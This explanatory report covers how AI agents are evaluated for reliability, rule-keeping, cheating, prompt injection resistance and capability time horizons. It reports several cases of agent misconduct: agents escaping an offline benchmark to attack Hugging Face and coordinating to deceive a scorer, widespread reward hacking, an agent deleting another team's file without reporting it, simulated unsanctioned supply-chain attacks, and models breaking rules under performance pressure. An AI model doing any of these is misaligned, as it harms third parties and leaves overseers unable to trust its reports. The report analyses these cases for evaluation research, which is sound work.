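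Much of the large apparent improvement in **calibration** follows automatically from higher accuracy. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would have a calibration score equal to its accuracy. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.12 above its accuracy, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 above and GPT-5.5 scored 0.09 above. By this measure, GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5.2 at assessing itself. Rabanser and colleagues also describe every agent as severely overconfident on τ-bench, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models. The best calibration score on GAIA is more impressive, at 0.97 for a model with an accuracy of 68.5%.

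**Discrimination** improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some newer models did worse. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 46.7% on GAIA and a discrimination score of 0.77. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an accuracy of 79.2% but a discrimination score of only 0.57, which means its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

**Robustness** to faults was close to perfect for most models, but the test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries each faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The chance of success is 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. With 20% of calls faulty, the agent sees an error in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

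Rewording reduced accuracy more, especially on GAIA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score on τ-bench is less meaningful, because it fails four-fifths of its tasks and so has little accuracy to lose.

Safety improved most clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, GPT-5.2 in 5% and GPT-5.5 in 6%. The most common violations across all models were financial, such as refunding the wrong amount. Both GPT models also had a mean severity above 0.5, so each must have committed at least one violation with the maximum weight. Nearly all models scored close to 1 for safety on GAIA, but GAIA is a question-answering test that offers few chances to commit financial violations.

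The overall conclusion depends on the benchmark. On τ-bench, the distance from a perfect reliability score fell from 0.30 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.11 for GPT-5.5, a drop that is hard to call small. On GAIA, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Comparing how fast reliability and accuracy improve also puts reliability at a disadvantage, because a weak agent can start with high scores for consistency and robustness, which leaves less room to improve.

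### When capability would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate measures of reliability would be redundant for an agent that always succeeds, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could justifiably be certain every time. But they argue that current models are far from that point, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

An agent with average accuracy *a* cannot have an outcome consistency score below (2*a* − 1)². At 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96, so the score can hardly vary. At 80% it is 0.36, so two agents with the same accuracy can differ widely in consistency. The metrics are therefore less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest, but scores could still vary considerably at the accuracies they observed.

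In an essay about the February version, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say reliability would stop mattering for high-stakes autonomous work once accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. A shop with 1,000 requests a month would then see between one failure a month and one every eight years. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that accuracy. The requirement is lower when a person checks the work. They think an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks could be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working on its own.

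They also acknowledge that reliability may be improving quickly in absolute terms, even if accuracy is improving faster. Extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in about three years, but they expect progress to slow because going from 99% to 99.9% should be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Models released since May 2026 could already have changed the trend.

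Even very high accuracy would not show that an agent is safe, because it can break rules on requests it completes, as the shop's agent did 12 times.

### When consistency is unwelcome

Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well for consistency but be useless. An agent that always follows the same steps may also badly handle an obstacle that another route would avoid.

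Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight the metrics or leave some out. A shop would want consistent outcomes, because two customers with the same claim should get the same answer. It might not care whether the agent checked the order before or after the refund policy, though an auditor reviewing the agent's work probably would. This makes the framework more useful to individual buyers, but two companies that choose different metrics cannot compare their overall scores.

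### The AI judge and the choice of tests

GPT-4o's judgements determine all the safety results. On PREreview, a site for public reviews of research papers, a review of the earlier, 14-model version points out that an AI system used to rate another's failures must itself be reliable, and nobody had fully established that this one was. Rabanser and colleagues accept the criticism and plan to add metrics that people have validated or that need no judge.

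They also convert the judge's ratings in a way that understates some harms. They instruct GPT-4o to rate errors from 0 to 10 and describe scores of 6 to 8, which include exposing personal data, as "high" severity. But the scoring formula treats scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5. If the refund agent sent a customer's address to a stranger, the judge could rate the error as high severity and the formula would still halve its weight. This makes the finding that most violations were of low to moderate severity less reassuring.

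The review on PREreview also objects to relying on an agent's self-reported confidence. Rabanser and colleagues answer that people who use leading models through standard interfaces can't see the internal signals that other methods need, and that using a second model to judge confidence adds cost and delay. Self-reports are therefore a fair test of the confidence estimates a business could get in practice, even if a developer with full access to the model could do better.

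The choice of benchmarks is harder to defend. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and that they tried only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, on each. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, which shows how much the task matters. A hospital could not use either score to predict how well an agent would handle patient records.

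The results also depend on how evaluators change the task. A good paraphrase keeps the original meaning, which is difficult to guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a request to fly with three checked bags becomes a request to bring three bags in total. This example comes from a stronger set of rewordings than the main results use. If an agent booked the wrong baggage in response, the rewording would have caused the error.

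Testing agents with different disturbances can lead to opposite conclusions. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents handled changes to their environment well but had more trouble with rewording. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) report in *Consistency as a Testable Property* that agents which cope with rewording can be brittle when the structure of a task changes. Their changes were more drastic than Rabanser's. In a programming benchmark, for example, they moved the problem description into a simulated issue tracker, so the agent had to retrieve it before it could start.

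Raj and colleagues also offer a better way to tell whether a disturbance has affected an agent's behaviour. They run the original and altered tasks several times each, then test whether the sequences of actions differ more between the two versions than within each one. A ratio of accuracies can't separate the disturbance's effect from random variation, because an erratic agent may do worse on the altered tasks by chance.

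Rabanser and colleagues study only natural variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attacks. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user doesn't share.

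## Testing whether agents break rules in staged tasks

In a staged test, the evaluator sets up a situation in which the agent might break a rule, runs the agent on invented data, and checks what it does. A shop could use one to learn how its agent treats fraudsters. To rule out a severe violation rate of 1 in 10,000 from real use, the shop would need 30,000 clean requests, and few of those would involve fraud. With invented data, a tester can run 200 fraudulent requests in an afternoon, and nobody loses money if the agent pays out.

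Staging is even more useful when the behaviour is dangerous. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI tested whether the model, when asked only to complete a security exercise, would attack outside organisations through the software they rely on. Language models simulated the whole setting, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did reached a real system. AISI could therefore switch off the filters that normally block such attacks and see what the model attempted. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

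A staged test is harmless only if the agent stays inside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

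### Refusing, resisting and keeping to the rules

Staged tests can measure three different abilities:

- **Refusing harmful requests.** The person giving the instructions wants something harmful. For example, a customer asks the refund agent to help forge a receipt.
- **Resisting hostile content.** The request is honest, but something the agent reads while working on it contains a prompt injection.
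- **Keeping to rules during legitimate work.** Nobody has bad intentions, but the quickest way to finish the job is to skip a required check.

Developers test separately whether an agent refuses harmful requests, resists prompt injection and obeys restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, covers these in different sections. A shop's agent may turn away every forger but still skip checks for honest customers, so the shop needs results for all three.

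### Completion under policy

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) mainly tests the third ability, though some of its rules also test resistance to hostile content. Its 375 tasks take place in three business web applications, used for managing software projects, an online shop and customer records. The tasks carry 3,057 rules in total. For example, an agent may have to ask before deleting a customer record, stay out of financial reports, or avoid inventing a bank account number to fill in a form. Company rules take priority over the user's wishes, and both take priority over the task instructions.

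The main metric is completion under policy, which gives credit for a task only if the agent finishes it without a single violation:

completion under policy = tasks completed with no violation ÷ all tasks

For the refund agent this is 908 ÷ 1,000, or 90.8%, against a raw completion rate of 92%.

The gap was much larger for the three web agents that Levy and colleagues tested. All three ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but they show how the metric behaves.

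| Agent | Raw completion | Completion under policy | Share of completed tasks with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

These results are generous, because an agent got credit if any of three attempts succeeded. The agents completed only 2% to 5% of tasks within the rules on all three attempts.

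The score also depends on how many rules the tester writes. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while raw completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack good ways to handle several rules at once, but more rules also mean more chances to break one. If raw completion was about 24% throughout, the agents kept the single rule in about 75% of the tasks they completed. With five independent rules of equal difficulty, they would keep all five in about 24% of completed tasks (0.75⁵), slightly less than the 29% or so they achieved.

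Completion under policy does not reflect violations in tasks the agent fails to complete. The refund agent broke a rule in 20 tasks and failed to complete eight of them, and the metric treats those eight like any other failure. An agent that sent a customer's address to a stranger and then gave up on the refund would get the same score as one that only gave up.

### Scoring the process as well as the outcome

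The violation rate includes those eight tasks:

violation rate = tasks with at least one violation ÷ all tasks attempted

For the refund agent this is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. Levy and colleagues instead use the risk ratio, which divides the number of violations of each type by the number of rules of that type. If every refund request came with five rules, and the agent broke only one rule in each of the 20 tasks, its ratio over all types would be 20 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4%. A buyer who compares a 2% agent with a 0.4% agent should first check that both figures use the same denominator. The published ratios are also hard to check. AgentWorkflowMemory broke 37 of 322 rules about user consent. The formula gives about 11.5%, but the paper reports 0.44%.

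Both measures require the evaluator to examine what the agent did along the way. Suppose the refund agent opens several other customers' records while looking for an order, then pays the right customer the right amount. The refund is correct, so only the log of the agent's actions shows the problem. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, guidance from an American health-care coalition, recommends reporting success together with compliance for this reason. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a small error early in a long task can lead to a serious action later. A log can show where the trouble began, which helps the developer fix it.

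Process scoring requires someone to define violations in advance, and a rule that is too strict will penalise good work. In ST-WebAgentBench, for example, a program compares the agent's request for consent with a required message. The program allows some variation in wording, but an agent that asks clearly in very different words could still fail.

### Tests of pressure and temptation

Newer benchmarks give the agent a reason to break the rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ties each scenario to a performance target and presents it in two versions. In the "mandated" version, the instructions directly require the result. In the "incentivised" version, the agent is only under pressure to perform well. For example, a refund agent might be ordered to bring this month's refunds below a certain sum, or might learn only that its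 managers judge it by that sum. The second version is meant to separate an agent's own decision to break a rule from obedience to a bad order.

Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8% across 12 models, and most models had rates of 25% or above. When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own actions, the models often called those actions unethical. Ignorance of the rule can't explain those cases, so clearer rules might not prevent them.

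Other tests look for cheating, also known as reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the work properly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Many had looked up published solutions. When the instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but warnings increased it for four models. A violation rate therefore applies to an agent with a particular set of instructions, and anyone who rewrites them needs to test again.

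Cheating also spoils tests that aren't designed to measure it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and notes that a model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the test. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one set of cybersecurity tests broke the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%.

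### Gray Swan's tracker

The widest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. Its test of cheating puts 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that the scenarios use 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

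The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

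The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller differences could be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The average also doesn't show which scenarios an agent cheats in. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2. An agent that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario would get the same score. A company whose work resembled the scenario where the first agent always cheated would have good reason to avoid that agent, but might accept the second. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which are more useful to a buyer than the overall ranking.

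Deleting a colleague's file is minor compared with attacking another company. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that minor misbehaviour is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Faisal cites some evidence for this from research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a shop can't use that research to convert a 4.1% cheating rate into a rate of harmful refunds.

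### What "unsafe" means in each test

| Test | What counts against the agent | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Breaking a written rule of the company, user or task | Tasks completed with no violation |
| *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* | Breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint to meet a target | Violations under pressure |
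| Kouremetis | Passing a task without solving it legitimately | Tasks passed, with and without cheating |
| Gray Swan, cheating | Cheating on an ordinary task | Runs with cheating, averaged over scenarios |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection | Following an attacker's planted instructions | Chance that at least one of several attacks works |

Results from different tests are not interchangeable, even when the numbers match. The worst results in the 2025 benchmark of performance targets and in Gray Swan's test of cheating are both 62.8%, but this is a coincidence, as the tests are different and were run on different models.

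The prompt injection results need particular care because the same model can appear to fail almost always or only occasionally, depending on whether a headline uses the failure rate for a series of attacks or for a single attack. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL a 94.3% chance of giving way at least once in 15 different attacks. If each attack had the same independent chance *p* of working, then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.943, so *p* would be about 17%.

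Model rankings agree across some tests and change across others. Gray Swan tests how well a model's safeguards hold up when people seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Three models from November 2026 have results on these tests and on cheating:

| Model | Cheating | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
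| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The models are in the same order in all three columns. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because two random rankings of three models would match one time in six, and the two misuse tests are very similar.

The models rank differently on prompt injection than on cheating. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted injection best, with a 2.3% and 2.5% chance of giving way within 15 attacks, and the Claude models were close behind. But the Gemini 4 models cheated at least about twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A business whose agent reads email from strangers might reasonably choose a Gemini model, while one that mainly worries about skipped checks might choose Claude, so neither could rely on a single "safest model" ranking.

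GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessors in AISI's simulated attacks, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result in Gray Swan's test of cheating. The names are similar, but these are different versions in different tests, so Gray Swan's result doesn't establish that OpenAI fixed the problem AISI found.

### Who chooses the scenarios

A tester's choice of scenarios can decide the result. In ST-WebAgentBench, 197 of the 375 tasks involve managing software projects and only eight involve running an online shop. An agent could fail all eight and still do well overall, so the overall score would be of little use to an online shop.

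Levy and colleagues reply that they based their six categories of rules on incident summaries, earlier research and the concerns of ten senior people at companies that might use such agents. They also designed the benchmark so that others can add tasks and rules. This is a good answer for buyers with time to write their own tests, but those who want a ready-made score still depend on somebody else's priorities.

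User complaints provide a rough check on those priorities. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of the reports, destructive actions in 17.2%, and reward hacking in 6.0%. Nobody has verified the reports, and many come from programmers' websites, so the proportions may not hold for refund agents. The proportions also depend on how each category is defined. Gray Swan's test counted the agent that deleted another team's file as a cheat, but a user might have reported it as overeager or destructive.

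Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident, but this prevents outsiders from judging whether each scenario was fair. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It pays for its public tests itself and, according to Faisal, has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but buyers still have to trust its judgement about what counts as cheating.

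### Who judges the runs

Like the Princeton team, many designers of staged tests use a language model to read the logs, so their results also depend on how reliable the judge is. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks with human review: a language model as judge, tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edited test files. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. This is less reassuring for borderline cases, such as an agent that leaves out a minor but relevant fact when answering a customer.

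Having people confirm what the judge finds removes false alarms but does not reveal the cases it missed. NIST had human reviewers check every instance of successful cheating that it reported from its AI-assisted search, but it warns that the search may have missed others, so its figures are counts of detected cases and not true rates. Missed cases may help explain why audits disagree so much. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passed tasks, and cites earlier audits of the Cybench cybersecurity benchmark that found it in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful ones. The audits also covered different models and used different denominators.

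A program can replace the judge when the rule is precise. ST-WebAgentBench automatically checks page addresses, clicks and typed text, which makes its verdicts repeatable. But "do not open this page" is much easier for a program to check than "do not mislead the customer", so benchmarks without judges tend to contain the rules that are easiest to check.

### Agents that look safe because they do little

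An agent that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero. A weak agent can also have a low rate because it fails at its tasks. In the ST-WebAgentBench results, WebVoyager completed the fewest tasks, but 80% of those it completed involved no violation, the highest share of any agent tested. Levy and colleagues explain that WebVoyager seldom got far enough for the rules to apply, not that it behaved more safely.

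Their main remedy is to measure completion under policy, a metric on which an agent that does nothing scores zero. WebVoyager came last on it. Lack of skill is less likely to explain the best results in Gray Swan's test, where GPT-6.2 Astra avoided cheating, because that model is one of the most capable available.

Completion under policy still can't distinguish an overly cautious agent from one that breaks rules, because both can score low. An evaluator can tell them apart by counting how often each rule applied. Suppose an agent reaches the approval step for large refunds in 100 of 1,000 tasks and skips it in 10. Its violation rate is 1% of all tasks but 10% of the tasks where it could have skipped the step. A better model that reached the step in 500 tasks and skipped it at the same 10% rate would commit 50 violations.

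## Measuring how much an agent could do unaided

A more capable agent with the same habits can do more damage, so frontier AI laboratories and independent evaluators such as METR, a research nonprofit, measure capability directly. They reason that an AI system's unaided abilities limit the harm it could do alone. For example, a model that can't break into another company's servers won't do so, whatever anyone tells it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a search for better predictors of capabilities that could lead to "loss of control", in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system.

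An agent's conduct can change when somebody rewrites its instructions, as Kouremetis found with cheating, so a limit that doesn't depend on good conduct is useful. Low capability is evidence that an agent can't do some kinds of harm, and it was METR's main reason for agreeing in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low. But high capability isn't evidence that a system will do harm, so companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. According to *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026), OpenAI has thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

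The measured limit depends on how hard the testers try to find it, because an agent with poor tools will look weaker than it is. Before running the full test, METR tries different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability.

### How METR works out a time horizon

METR introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes results, describes the procedure:

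1. Write self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score as a pass or a fail.
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
3. Run the AI system on each task several times, and have people review any runs that may have passed by cheating.
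4. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

METR often has no usable record of how long a task takes a human, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in the set METR used for most of 2026.

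The curve has two parameters for each AI system. One is *h*, the 50% horizon. The other is the slope *b*, which determines how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the probability of success *p* follows from:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)

When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%. Turning the equation around gives the horizon for any other success rate:

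horizon at success rate *p* = *h* ÷ 2^*d*, where *d* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ÷ *b*

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. For 80% success, ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) is 1.386, so *d* = 1.386 ÷ 0.6 = 2.31. Halving the task length 2.31 times gives an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours.

| Success rate | Halvings (*d*) | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2.3 | 1.6 hours |
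| 90% | 3.7 | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 7.7 | 2.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 11.5 | 10 seconds |

The same agent can therefore look ready for a full working day or for almost nothing, depending on how often it has to succeed.

### The newest figures and their uncertainty

Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's 50% horizon at 4 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR updated its results on 20 November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, or less than fourfold growth a year.

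The uncertainty in time horizon estimates is large. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is over 12 times the lower. If horizons double every 3.6 months, going from the lower bound to the upper would take about 13 months.

The estimate also moves with the analysis. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, tried several reasonable alternatives on Claude Opus 4.6.

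| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Capping every task length at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Counting all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | about 8 hours, but possibly anywhere from 5 to 12 |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours |

Giving the agent extra successes shortens its 50% horizon because of how the logistic curve is fitted. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so occasional failures there force a shallower fit. Without those failures the curve is steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. Leaving out public tasks changes the result almost entirely because it removes a handful of long AI research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those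 problems.

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error. When METR (2026) introduced the set of 228 tasks, it reported that only 31 took 8 hours or longer and none took more than 30 hours. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes tasks with much longer estimated times, but such estimates are imprecise. METR calculated that 80% of its earlier estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task that an expert puts at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160.

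The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, METR discards the attempts that people failed, and taking those into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A regulator could therefore have some confidence in a rule based on the pace of progress, but a rule that applied to every model with a horizon above 40 hours would misclassify many models.

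Equal steps in a horizon may not mean equal steps in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The result also casts doubt on the 99% horizon of 2.4 minutes in the worked example, because task length is a poor guide to difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes.

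### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Developers worry more about an AI system's ability to help build its successor than about most other capabilities, because it could increase all the others. A system that did much of this work could produce far more capable models before anyone had prepared safeguards for them.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

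In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week, after seeing internal evidence, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

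METR based these numbers on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than on the time horizon. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. Nguyen and Fithian point out that such an index can be broader than a time horizon but is harder to interpret, because its scores don't correspond to anything like hours of work.

Doubling the rate of progress also requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra reasons that progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, so to double it through research alone, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easiest discoveries running out, Cotra gives a very uncertain estimate of tenfold for labour, close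 to the twelvefold figure that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Under the policy, expecting such progress would be enough to cross it, even if no one had observed the progress yet.

A threshold that required firm observations could trigger safeguards too late, because capabilities are growing fast and the intervals are wide. But outsiders cannot check an expectation, and in this case they can only partly check the observations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

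Judgement also played a large part when METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on one task, called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but it was uncertain. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

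### What a time horizon leaves out

METR says a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone, such as the 45-minute turns in Claude Code, though people often read it that way. It notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

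A 50% success rate is of little use to a business that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. The agent in the worked example, which has an eight-hour horizon, would succeed on 98.4% of refund requests that take a clerk four minutes, and fail on 16 in every 1,000. This assumes that its success rate on refunds would follow the same pattern as on METR's software tasks. METR has declined to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

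For an evaluator worried about damage, however, a 50% success rate may be a sensible threshold. An agent that can break into a network half the time is already dangerous, particularly if it can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time, but METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that retrying helps less than this. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

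Most work is also messier than METR's tasks. METR says its horizons are closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do than to what an experienced employee could, and that agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

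OpenAI's figures for its own research agents show a similar gap. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts their horizon far below a working week. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI. But Naam extrapolated the benchmark-based horizons from scores on the Epoch index, so the ratio does not compare OpenAI's figures with METR's measurements.

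An agent can also do some kinds of harm without a long time horizon. A skilled person can delete a database in moments, so an agent with a horizon of a few minutes could do what Replit's agent did. A refund agent could send a thousand payments to the wrong people without attempting a difficult task. Evaluators can fairly respond that capability thresholds exist to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control, which would probably take long and skilled work. But a low time horizon does not show that a shop can safely let an agent issue refunds.

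### Autonomy below the danger line

Presgraves, an independent researcher, objects that safety policies treat autonomy only as a hazard. Anthropic's policy named "low-level autonomous capabilities" as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and OpenAI treats long-range autonomy and self-replication as research topics. Neither company grades self-directed behaviour below the level it considers dangerous. An agent that only answers questions and one that looks for work overnight could both be well below that level. Time horizons don't distinguish these agents either, because they measure what a system can do after somebody gives it a task.

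Presgraves's alternative is the Autonomous Agency Scale, which has seven dimensions, including goal formation and persistence over time. An evaluator gives each one two scores from 0 to 5, one for when people are using the system and one for when it is idle. To score 4 while idle, a system has to pass the "Idle-Gap Test", in which the evaluator considers a period with no prompts, scheduled jobs or outside events and checks whether the system still does anything. Producing a report every night scores 2, because it follows a schedule. Responding suitably to an outside event scores 3.

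| System | Average score in use | Average score while idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion program | 3.71 | 3.86 |
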